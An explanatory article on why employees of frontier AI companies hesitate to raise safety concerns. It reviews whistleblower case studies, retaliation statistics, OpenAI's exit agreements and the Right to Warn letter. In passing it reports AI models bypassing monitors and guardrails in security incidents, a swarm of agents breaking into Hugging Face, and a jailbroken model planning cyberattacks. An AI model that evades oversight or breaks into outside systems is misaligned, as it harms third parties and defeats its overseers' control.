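# What deters AI-company employees from raising safety concerns

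## How employees raise safety concerns, and why AI companies depend on it

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who could act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. At these companies, the danger is often the behaviour of a model that few outsiders have examined.

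Suppose an engineer at one of these companies believes it released a model after too little safety testing. The evaluation team asked for three weeks and got four days. She tells nobody for a month. Then she has to decide whom to tell, if anyone: her manager, the compliance office, a board member, a state regulator, a senator's staff or a reporter.

A tip is a single report of wrongdoing or danger, and one case may involve several tips. Internal reporting goes to managers, compliance staff or the board. External reporting goes to regulators, legislators, journalists or the public. Retaliation is any harm done to an employee because she reported, including exclusion, demotion, dismissal, lawsuits and threats. A deterrent is anything that makes an employee less likely to report.

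### From manager to public

Employees can share a worry with colleagues for a long time before anyone reports it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one colleague responded in an employees' group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". Coxon's posts were whistleblowing because they put the warning before the public, while the chat would count only if someone reading it had the power to act.

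*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a late 2025 Transformer article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, including on Edward Snowden's disclosures, describes the usual next steps. Sources first raise the matter informally, generally more than once. Almost all then try an official channel and fail, and only then approach the press or legislators. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) also found a shift toward outsiders, but half of first tips already went to them, rising to at least 83% of final tips. Informal conversations with managers leave little trace in press coverage, which might explain some of the difference.

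The AI cases on record appear to follow a similar path. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies and lobbies on their behalf, counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. In one case, at Elon Musk's company xAI, former employees said that safety staff had "repeatedly warned management" that the company's tools could enable child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI, newspapers reported the story in February 2026.

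Official channels differ in who receives the reports. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees report concerns through the company's existing channels, anonymously if they choose, and promises to protect them from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists a company's board and a designated government body as possible recipients. When Transformer examined OpenAI's channels, they ran through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint turned into a dispute.

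Independent evaluators fit neither category of recipient well. AI developers increasingly give them access to their models, and some employees talk to them as part of their work. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an evaluator. Koch (2026) gives both accounts of the dismissals in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the researchers replied that they did not believe they had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. Koch and his co-authors, who are advocates for whistleblowers, side with the researchers. Whoever is right, an employee watching the dispute would have trouble telling where ordinary work with an evaluator ends and unauthorised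 disclosure begins.

### What outsiders cannot see

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that AI companies face little of the outside oversight that drug companies and nuclear plants do. Drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the regulator before and during testing, and American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. The paper is about internal deployment, the use of an AI system only within the organisation that built it. Once a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, competitors and the press, but they have none of these sources for a model used only inside the company. Such a model may also run with fewer safeguards. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and may let a system change experimental code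 or launch training runs.

AI companies use their models internally before releasing them, sometimes long before. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raised the possibility that companies would keep their most advanced systems in-house permanently. By November 2026, people inside the companies were debating this. More than two dozen anonymous sources told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Outsiders cannot check these claims. Anthropic replied that "keeping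 a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if that harms its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. If the companies do stop releasing their strongest models, those models will not receive the outside scrutiny that follows a release.

Test results are mostly confidential too. In September 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported on investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which summarised the report, models had bypassed monitors and guardrails in these cases. Most of the results were not public, and none of the incidents had caused tangible harm as far as the sources knew. The companies deliberately provoke such behaviour in safety tests, so the tens of thousands of incidents may not all be accidents.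 OpenAI had disclosed six instances of concerning behaviour in the preceding weeks, but only people with access to the rest can say whether those six were typical.

Outsiders sometimes discover safety problems at AI companies without an employee's warning. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Outsiders can discover a problem this way only after it has harmed someone outside the company, and a warning would be most useful before then.

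Companies can also invite outsiders to look for problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But Rein needed Anthropic's permission, and he saw only some of the systems.

Mandatory disclosures give officials limited information. California's SB 53, a transparency law signed in September 2025, requires frontier AI developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Kwon and Casper point out that these summaries are confidential and omit the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify them. Officials therefore have little to check a reassuring summary against unless someone who saw the tests contacts them.

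Better official information would reduce this dependence on insiders but not end it. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) compare AI with securities trading, which is thoroughly regulated and has well-understood offences. Even there, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Bullock and Arnold expect insiders to remain a key source of information on AI, however sophisticated the government's other methods become.

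### Dangers that break no law

The engineer's company may also have done nothing illegal. Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical close to hers. A routine internal evaluation shows that a new model, with a bit of jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to circumvent, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but Bullock and Arnold consider the illegality "highly uncertain" before one. They also doubt that an employee who told a government agency in confidence would have any legal recourse if the company fired her.

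They were writing before SB 53 became law, and the law closes only part of the gap. It protects safety disclosures only above a "catastrophic" threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The attacks in the hypothetical would fall well short of the damage figure. A federal bill that would protect warnings of "substantial and specific" danger was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

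In the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas "many of the risks we are concerned about are not ...". Six of the thirteen signatories counted by TIME signed anonymously. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind.

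The missing law affects employees' decisions to report as well as their protection if they do. An accountant who finds a forged invoice can show it to an investigator, who knows what forgery is. The engineer has a judgement about how much testing would have been enough, which could be wrong and which her colleagues may reasonably disagree with. She is therefore less sure that she should report, and whoever receives her report can dismiss it more easily.

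### The engineer's decision

A simple inequality helps to keep the pressures on her apart. It is this reference's own illustration and comes from no study. The engineer reports when

p × B + M > r × L + S

The left side gives the reasons to speak, where p is her estimate of the chance that someone acts on her report, B is the value she places on stopping the harm, and M is the moral burden of knowing and saying nothing. The right side gives the reasons to keep quiet, where r is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss it would bring, and S is the loss of status, meaning standing or belonging among colleagues and peers. L can be very large at an AI company. According to Transformer, most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

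Fear of retaliation depends on how likely retaliation is (r) and how much the employee would lose (L). A threat raises r, and a large block of shares she would forfeit raises L. Because the two are multiplied, even a small chance of dismissal can matter a lot to someone with a lot to lose.

Futility, the expectation that nothing will be done about a report, lowers p, which reduces the weight of B, however large B is. If an engineer is certain that nobody will act on her report, even the belief that a model could kill thousands of people gives her no reason to make it, and only M can still motivate her.

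Loss of status, S, has its own term because it can happen without any decision by the employer. Colleagues may stop asking an employee for her opinion, or friends at other companies may hear that she is difficult. S is the loss she expects on average, so it already includes the chance that nobody minds. If her manager removes her from a project for reporting, that loss counts in L instead.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, M is 10, L is 100, S is 15, p is 0.25 and r is 0.3. The left side is 35 and the right is 45, so she stays silent. Halving the chance of retaliation or removing the loss of status would lower the right side to 30, and she would report. She would also report if p doubled, which would raise the left side to 60. Because any one of these changes would be enough, we can't tell from her silence alone which deterrent was the main one. If p were zero, however, the left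 side would fall to 10, and she would stay silent even with complete protection from retaliation, because the loss of status would keep the right side at 15.

She can also repeat the calculation for each person she might tell. Telling her manager may carry little risk of retaliation and a fair chance of action, so it would be sensible to start there. If the manager does nothing, the employee lowers her estimate of p for internal channels, and a regulator or a reporter may look better despite the higher risk. This would produce the pattern whistleblowers tend to follow, reporting internally first and then externally. An employee whose estimate of p drops for every recipient at once would stop raising the concern.

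People who have studied or worked in these companies disagree about what deters employees most. The retaliation view is that employees keep quiet because they expect to lose their jobs, shares or careers if they speak. The status view is that the stronger pressure comes from colleagues, in a small field where work and friendship overlap and a reputation for disloyalty spreads quickly. The futility view is that many employees would accept the risk if they thought anyone would act on what they reported. The companies' view is that they already welcome dissent and punish only breaches of confidentiality.

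## What thirty documented whistleblower cases show

Real cases offer one way to test these views. In a study published in March 2026, Beri and Baker recorded which pressures each of 30 whistleblowers had faced, hoping to learn how governments should design a whistleblower office for AI. Loss of status was more common than retaliation or futility by only one or two cases, and the order changes if you treat the missing data differently.

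### Choosing and coding the cases

Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from an online encyclopedia's list of major whistleblowers and a timeline of American whistleblowers from the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020, so all predate ChatGPT. They include John Michael Gravitt, a General Electric foreman who accused the company of false billing for work on a bomber; Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme; and Chelsea Manning, who leaked military documents to WikiLeaks. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, and at least ten were executives, perhaps because executives see more of what a company does.

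Beri and Baker drew cases at random, which kept them from picking ones that suited a theory. But the lists they drew from favour people who became well known, and random selection couldn't correct for that.

Using several published accounts of each case, they filled in 58 fields, including when the person discovered the wrongdoing, whom the person told, what happened afterwards, and what encouraged or discouraged reporting. For every possible motive or deterrent, they entered yes, no or unclear. For example, if an engineer told a reporter years later that she had expected to lose her job, they would enter yes for retaliation. If no one described how her colleagues felt about people who report, they would enter unclear for loss of status.

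Motives were much easier to code than deterrents. In four cases, Beri and Baker could not decide whether a moral motive was present, compared with 13 cases for futility. They explain that it is harder to find out what a whistleblower had to overcome than what motivated them. This is plausible, since journalists nearly always ask why someone spoke up but may never ask what almost stopped them.

The deterrents were also defined differently. Beri and Baker counted a social deterrent as present if the person "stood to lose social status by whistleblowing", for example because they worked somewhere that strongly discouraged it. Someone in such a workplace could therefore be counted even if she did not care what her colleagues thought of her. Harm to the organisation counted only if the prospect of it had actually deterred the person. Loss of status, the deterrent found in the most cases, was therefore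 easier to count as present.

### Why the counts cannot rank the deterrents

The table gives the counts for all five deterrents. Beri and Baker published the ranges in the first three rows; the other two ranges and the last column follow from their counts.

| Deterrent | Yes | No | Unclear | Range, out of all 30 | Share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of status (social factors) | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% | 14/21 (67%) |
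| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% | 13/18 (72%) |
| Futility (no trust in action) | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% | 12/17 (71%) |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% | 5/17 (29%) |
| Harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% | 2/27 (7%) |

The ranges are wide because some cases are unclear. For loss of status, 14 of the 30 people definitely lost it, which gives the lower figure of 47%. Adding all nine unclear cases gives the upper figure of 77% (23 of 30). The true figure for these 30 people lies between the two, provided that Beri and Baker coded the known cases correctly.

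Loss of status ranks first on the lower figures, one case ahead of retaliation and two ahead of futility. On the upper figures, retaliation and futility tie at 25 cases and loss of status ranks third. The last column leaves out the unclear cases and shows the yeses as a percentage of the cases with a known answer. On that measure, retaliation ranks first at 72%, followed by futility at 71% and loss of status at 67%.

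None of these methods is clearly right. Using the lower figures means assuming that every unclear case is a no, which is unlikely. Leaving out the unclear cases means assuming that they resemble the known ones, which is also doubtful, because a journalist is more likely to mention that a whistleblower feared dismissal than that she didn't. If so, the unclear cases contain a larger share of noes than the known ones, and the shares in the last column are too high. The error could also differ between deterrents, which might change their order again.

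Even with perfect coding, 30 cases would be too few to show whether loss of status or futility is more common. Suppose that every unclear case was really a no and that the 30 people were a random sample of all whistleblowers. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true rates that would fit the count reasonably well, would then be 30% to 64% for loss of status (14 of 30) and 25% to 58% for futility (12 of 30). These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples. Any true rate between 30% and 58% would fit both counts.

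Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide here because both counts come from the same 30 people, but a direct comparison doesn't support the ranking either. The evidence for ranking status loss above doubt would be strongest if all 12 people who doubted anyone would act also stood to lose status, and two more stood to lose status without having that doubt. The difference would then rest on those two people. If each were equally likely to have either deterrent alone, both would have the same one half the time. If more people had only one of the two deterrents, a lead of two would be even weaker evidence. Reliably detecting a gap this small would usually take several hundred cases.

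The counts support a few weaker conclusions. Harm to the organisation was a less common deterrent than the other three main ones. Even if all three of its unclear cases were yeses, it would have only five, compared with 12 confirmed cases of futility. Legal consequences were probably less common too, with five yeses and 12 noes, but this assumes that most of the 13 unclear cases were not yeses. Loss of status, retaliation and futility were each present in at least 40% of the cases, which is enough evidence for a policymaker who wants to address all three, as several of Beri and Baker's ten recommendations do.

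The coding also doesn't record how strong each deterrent was. In the engineer's inequality, a yes for loss of status shows that S is above zero, but S could be 1 or 50. A few awkward lunches and the loss of every friend in the field both count as a yes. Many of these people also faced several pressures at once. The three main deterrents have 39 yeses among at most 30 people, so at least five people must have faced more than one. The coding doesn't show which pressure came closest to keeping those people quiet.

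### What moved them to speak

Moral motives were far more common than any deterrent. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in 26 of the 30 cases (87%) and could not rule one out in the other four. Ten people also seemed to have a grudge, and eight had some prospect of financial gain. Only one expected to gain status by speaking. Morality was the only apparent motive in at least two cases, and possibly as many as 11. Markopolos is the only person whose sole motive may have been money.

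Whistleblowers have reason to describe themselves as principled, and sympathetic reporters may repeat that description. Beri and Baker say they guarded against this by reading accounts from several perspectives, using a range of sources, and comparing each whistleblower's incentives with those of the other people involved. They also cite similar findings from *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010), which drew on interviews with 26 whistleblowers. The most common motive was integrity, which 11 people gave. Seven spoke of justice, seven of altruism or public safety, and five of protecting themselves from blame.

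This support is weaker than it looks, because Kesselheim and colleagues also relied on what whistleblowers said about themselves, so the same objection applies. All 26 said the financial reward had not motivated them, but all of them received one, with a median of $3 million after fees and taxes. Their denials could be true, since only six had set out to use the law that pays such rewards. Most of the others came across it after seeing a lawyer about something else, or after family or friends encouraged them to sue. The two studies also may not be fully independent. David Franklin is among Beri and Baker's 30, and his complaint led to the $430 million Warner-Lambert settlement over the drug Neurontin, one of the 17 cases from which Kesselheim and colleagues drew their interviewees.

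I would expect strong moral motives in this sample anyway, however common or rare they are among employees in general.

According to the inequality, when the chance of success is low and the risk is high, a person reports only if M is large. Employees with a smaller M faced the same dangers and said nothing, so they are not on any list of whistleblowers. Several people interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues described such coworkers and said that most were unwilling to risk their jobs, for personal or family reasons.

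### Whom they told

At least two-thirds of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and at least 77% reported while they still worked for the organisation.

Other research supports Beri and Baker's finding that whistleblowers turn increasingly to outsiders, but not their even split between internal and external first tips. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, studied 868 cases from a British advice line for people with concerns about wrongdoing at work. People generally raised their concern internally two or even three times before going outside, if they went outside at all. Each new attempt tended to go to someone more independent than the last. Among the drug-company whistleblowers, 18 of the 22 insiders first tried to fix the problem internally.

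Advice-line callers are not typical employees either, since people seldom call an advice line when their manager has dealt with the problem. The advisers also help callers stay protected by British whistleblowing law, which may affect whom the callers tell. But the drug-company cases were American, so the difference can't be due only to British law.

A more likely explanation is that the sample consists of famous cases. Vandekerckhove and Phillips cite two surveys of Australian public servants in which 97% of whistleblowing started internally and 90% stayed internal. In Beri and Baker's sample, at most five of the 30 people (17%) made their last tip internally. Lists of famous whistleblowers miss concerns that a manager resolves in a week, and those that a manager ignores and the employee drops, because such concerns rarely make the news.

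This matters especially for the futility view. An employee who reports to her manager twice, gets no response and gives up has learned to expect that nobody will act. Her case would be good evidence for that view, but it is very unlikely to be in the sample.

### What happened to them afterwards

Between 17 and 20 of the 30 people (57–67%) suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%). Beri and Baker used the term for anything from workplace hostility to treatment just short of death threats. Between six and nine people (20–30%) lost their jobs unfairly. At least four received death threats, including Gravitt, whom General Electric had laid off after he complained to his supervisors.

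Whistleblowing harmed the whistleblower's career in 43–57% of the cases, made little or no difference in 23–40%, and helped in 17–30%. Beri and Baker's example of a career that improved is Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement with the utility Pacific Gas and Electric and later became a clean-water activist. But Brockovich worked for the law firm suing the utility, so she did not have to report her own employer.

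The drug-company cases suggest that this difference matters. Of the four outsiders Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, none changed jobs after the settlement. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry. Eighteen insiders said their company had pressured them in response to their complaints, and at least eight described devastating financial consequences. One lost his house, his cars and his retirement savings. The cases took 4.9 years on average from filing to closure, so many waited years for any payment. The cases show that a whistleblower can win a large reward and still lose her career, but these disputes were unusually long and hostile, and an employee who raises a concern with her manager should not expect the same odds.

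Fear of retaliation depends on what employees expect, which may be wrong, so high rates of retaliation don't by themselves show that fear keeps people quiet. At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, but Beri and Baker could confirm that fear of it had been a deterrent for only 13. The 12 unclear cases could account for the gap, but some people may not have expected retaliation. Vandekerckhove and Phillips describe an earlier study in which Rothschild and Miethe interviewed more than 200 American whistleblowers and found that they almost never predicted the consequences accurately. Many had thought they were just raising a problem with their manager, who would fix it.

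Retaliation and loss of status are also hard to separate in these cases. Hostility from colleagues after a report could count as harassment, and fear of it could count as a social deterrent. Someone who feared being shunned by her team might be marked "yes" in both rows of the table.

### Who is missing from the sample

Only four of the 30 people are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it, but Manning and the intelligence contractor Reality Winner later lost it. Beri and Baker found the low number surprising, since anonymity makes retaliation harder. They offer two main explanations: anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, and distress may have affected people's decisions.

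The first explanation is better. For the second, Beri and Baker cite the drug-company interviews, in which 13 of the 26 people reported stress-related health problems such as insomnia and panic attacks. But those people were describing the effects of the dispute and the lawsuit, much of which came after they had decided to speak. Recent AI cases also suggest that lists of named people leave out many whistleblowers. AIWI counted 16 anonymous AI safety disclosures in one year, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. AIWI selected these cases, so they do not give a reliable rate, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that few whistleblowers want anonymity.

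The missing anonymous cases probably bias the deterrent counts too. AIWI says many people report anonymously because they fear retaliation. If so, the people who feared it most are the least likely to appear on a public list, and 13 of 30 understates how common the fear is among whistleblowers. The sample is also mostly American, so the fears in it partly reflect American employers and employment law.

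The most serious problem with this sample is that everyone in it spoke up, and adding more famous whistleblowers would not solve it. Each of the 30 overcame whatever deterrents they faced. A deterrent that worked every time would not appear in the table, and only evidence from employees who stayed silent could reveal it.

Suppose 200 employees discover a danger. Half worry mainly about losing status, and half mainly believe nobody will act. Forty of the first group report it anyway, but only ten of the second do. Anyone who studied only the 50 who reported would find worry about status four times as often as belief that nobody would act, even though that belief kept 90 people from reporting and worry about status kept 60.

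## The view that fear of retaliation keeps employees silent

Advocates for whistleblowers usually attribute employees' silence to fear of retaliation. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* states that "some of us [signatories] reasonably fear various forms of retaliation" and cites the history of such cases across the industry. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes that passage in arguing for a federal law.

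On this view, employers retaliate often and severely enough that a sensible employee keeps quiet. A victim can rarely prove why she lost her job, so the employer has little reason not to retaliate again. Colleagues who see what happened to her keep quiet without being threatened themselves.

Retaliation is hard to prove partly because an employer can create the grounds for a dismissal. Kesselheim and colleagues heard from drug-company whistleblowers whose duties changed after they complained. They could no longer meet their sales targets, which gave the company a reason to dismiss them. An AI company could similarly cut a researcher's share of computing power and then mark her down for a lack of results. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who, in an anonymous survey, expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels.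 When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, for reasons on which she and the company disagree, Sayidali and colleagues argued that the near-impossibility of proving retaliation was itself a message to everyone still working there.

Some whistleblowers say they bypassed their employer because they feared retaliation. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, read court documents from 1,335 cases that employees had brought under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Among the employees who went to the authorities without first telling their employer, almost 90% gave no reason, 9.4% said they feared retaliation, and 0.5% said their supervisor was involved in the fraud. This is modest evidence, because most of the complaints don't mention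 fear and a lawyer drafting one has an incentive to mention it, but it does come from people describing a choice they made before anyone could punish them.

### How often employers retaliate

Retaliation rates depend heavily on which whistleblowers a study counts. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each fraud, and found that employees had exposed 27. Dey and colleagues studied 897 employees who had reported internally before they sued.

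Surveys can reach employees whose reports never led to a lawsuit or a news story. The *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit association, asked employees who had reported misconduct whether they had experienced retaliation. The association asked again in 2020 for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021), and the 2023 edition of that report covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries.

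| Source | Group | Share who said they experienced retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds | 82% |
| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 drug-company insiders whose lawsuits succeeded | 82%, counting any pressure from the company |
| Dey and colleagues | 897 employees who reported internally, then sued | About 80% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | US employees who reported misconduct, 2017 survey | 44% |
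| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | US employees who reported misconduct, 2020 survey | 79% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative | Employees in 42 countries who reported misconduct, 2022–23 | 46% (median country) |

Advocates could fairly say that every one of these figures is high. But the top two are less solid than their agreement suggests.

The 82% from Dyck and colleagues is the share of named whistleblowers who said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. They list only 16 different people and mark 13 as having lost a job or duties. Two of the 13 are doubtful examples of retaliation. Weston Smith, a vice president at HealthSouth, received a 27-month sentence after the fraud came out. Carl Vogel, the new chief executive of the telecoms company ICG, forced it to reveal its misconduct, resigned, and was running another company within a year.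 They also mark William Kerley of JDN Realty as having kept his job, although he sued for wrongful dismissal and claimed losses that included the cost of losing it. Recoding those three people would give 12 of 16, or 75%. That is still a large majority, but with so few people, a few judgements can change the rate substantially.

The matching 82% from Kesselheim and colleagues covers more than retaliation, because four of their insiders described "positive persuasion", such as a promotion or money in return for silence. Five of the 22 insiders (23%) said they had lost their jobs, and five described blackballing, in which the company appeared to turn other employers against them. Dey and colleagues found that companies had fired 37% of their much larger group. The next most common forms of retaliation in that group were harassment (16%) and threats (10%). So among people whose disputes ended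 in a lawsuit, roughly four in five described some reprisal or pressure, and about a quarter to two-fifths said they had lost their jobs for speaking up.

The surveyed rate of retaliation in America rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020, but actual retaliation is unlikely to have more than tripled in seven years. The 2020 survey took place during the pandemic, and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative says it has changed how it asks its questions. In 2020, 92% of top managers who reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, compared with 45% of employees who managed nobody. For an engineer without staff, 45% is probably the better guide, and it is close to the median for the 42 countries. All of these figures measure perceived retaliation, and an employee who misses out on a promotion after making a report may wrongly blame the report.

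### Why named whistleblowers are a poor guide to the risk

Lawsuits and news stories, like the 30 famous cases, leave out most concerns that a manager quietly resolved. Suppose that 1,000 employees take a concern to their managers. The managers resolve 900 of the concerns, though the company still punishes 45 of the employees who raised them. The other 100 concerns become public disputes, and the company punishes 80 of those employees. A study of only the public disputes would find a retaliation rate of 80%, even though the rate among all 1,000 employees was 12.5%.

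Retaliation also helps turn a private complaint into a public dispute, because an employee who keeps her job has less reason to see a lawyer. Dyck and colleagues found wrongful dismissal suits in 29% of the cases with a named employee, but they could not tell whether those people had lost their jobs for complaining or complained because they had lost their jobs. In 10 of the 27 employee cases, the employees stayed anonymous, and nobody knows what happened to them. If anonymity protected them, they faced retaliation less often than the named employees did.

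Employees who stayed silent are missing here too, and Dyck and colleagues point out that this creates a bias in the opposite direction. If those employees kept quiet because they would have faced the worst consequences, rates among named whistleblowers could understate those consequences, while still overstating what happens to the average person who reports.

The size of the loss matters as well as its likelihood. Dey and colleagues followed up to 1,168 of the employees through public records and compared them with coworkers of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7% to 9% lower, or roughly $5,500 to $6,500, one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. They were no more likely to go bankrupt and not meaningfully more likely to divorce. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, 52% found a next job that was as good or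 better, after an average gap of about a year.

This is the best evidence against the idea that whistleblowing normally ruins a career, but it may be somewhat too optimistic. The income figure is the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so it misses someone who lost half her salary but stayed in the same house. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep an online profile up to date. And a good average outcome does little to reassure a person deciding whether to risk her own job, because her own outcome could be much worse.

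### John Barnett and Boeing

John Barnett's dispute with Boeing shows that a whistleblower can wait a long time for a resolution even when a law protects him. Barnett, a quality manager at the company's South Carolina plant, alleged that workers under pressure had fitted substandard parts to aircraft and that Boeing had retaliated against him for raising such problems. Boeing denied his claims.

The two allegations went to different agencies. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration upheld part of his safety complaint, finding that the plant had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. His allegation that Boeing had punished him went first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under American aviation law.

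An aviation employee has 90 days to file a retaliation complaint. According to Wilson and colleagues, OSHA took nearly four years to investigate Barnett's. Administrative delays added another three years before lawyers questioned him under oath. He died by suicide on the third day of questioning, in March 2024, before any judge had decided whether Boeing had retaliated.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the process leaves whistleblowers in limbo for too long and harms their finances and mental health. We can't tell from one death how often such harm occurs or how much the delay contributed to the death, nor does the case prove that Boeing retaliated. But an employee deciding whether to report would see that an official had confirmed part of Barnett's warning and that he still spent about seven years without a ruling on how Boeing had treated him. A wait like that increases L, the loss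 from retaliation in the engineer's inequality, even for someone who eventually wins.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Boeing's lawyers could dispute the company's reasons for treating Barnett as it did, whereas OpenAI set out the penalty for speaking in a written contract.

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he wrote there on 11 May that he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, known as a non-disparagement agreement, and a promise not to reveal that this agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the company shares or share units they had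 already earned. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017.

News outlets estimated Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said it was about 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $300,000 to $350,000. He wrote that he wanted to retain his "ability to criticize the company in the future" but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined continued to apply.

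A contract like this deters people differently from an angry manager. An engineer who complains at work has to guess r, the chance of retaliation, which might be 0.1 or 0.5. The exit agreement specified what departing employees could lose and which actions would put it at risk, and the company did not need a pretext to penalize them. Kokotajlo also stood to lose more at once than a typical whistleblower would lose in 250 years at the $6,500 a year that Dey and colleagues found.

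On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox, and by her account OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and signed off on them. OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested units, whether or not the person had signed the agreement. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual.

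If the memo is accurate, nobody lost equity. But the threat could still have kept people quiet, because those who signed couldn't know that the company would never carry it out. Adam Scholl, a researcher who co-wrote a LessWrong post on the subject, said over 500 people may have signed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, claimed that everyone had signed until Kokotajlo refused. If both are right, hundreds of people agreed to stay silent and only one is known to have refused. That fits the retaliation view, but it doesn't show that hundreds of people had warnings to give. Many may have had no complaint about OpenAI and seen no reason to give up valuable equity for a right they did not expect to use.

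### What the Right to Warn signatories asked for

Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the Right to Warn letter came together over the exit agreements and published the letter on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies for four commitments: to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements that prevent criticism, to create anonymous ways to report concerns, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. Leading AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

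The signatures support the retaliation view, because the people with the most to lose from OpenAI hid their identities. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, as did two former employees. Five other former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

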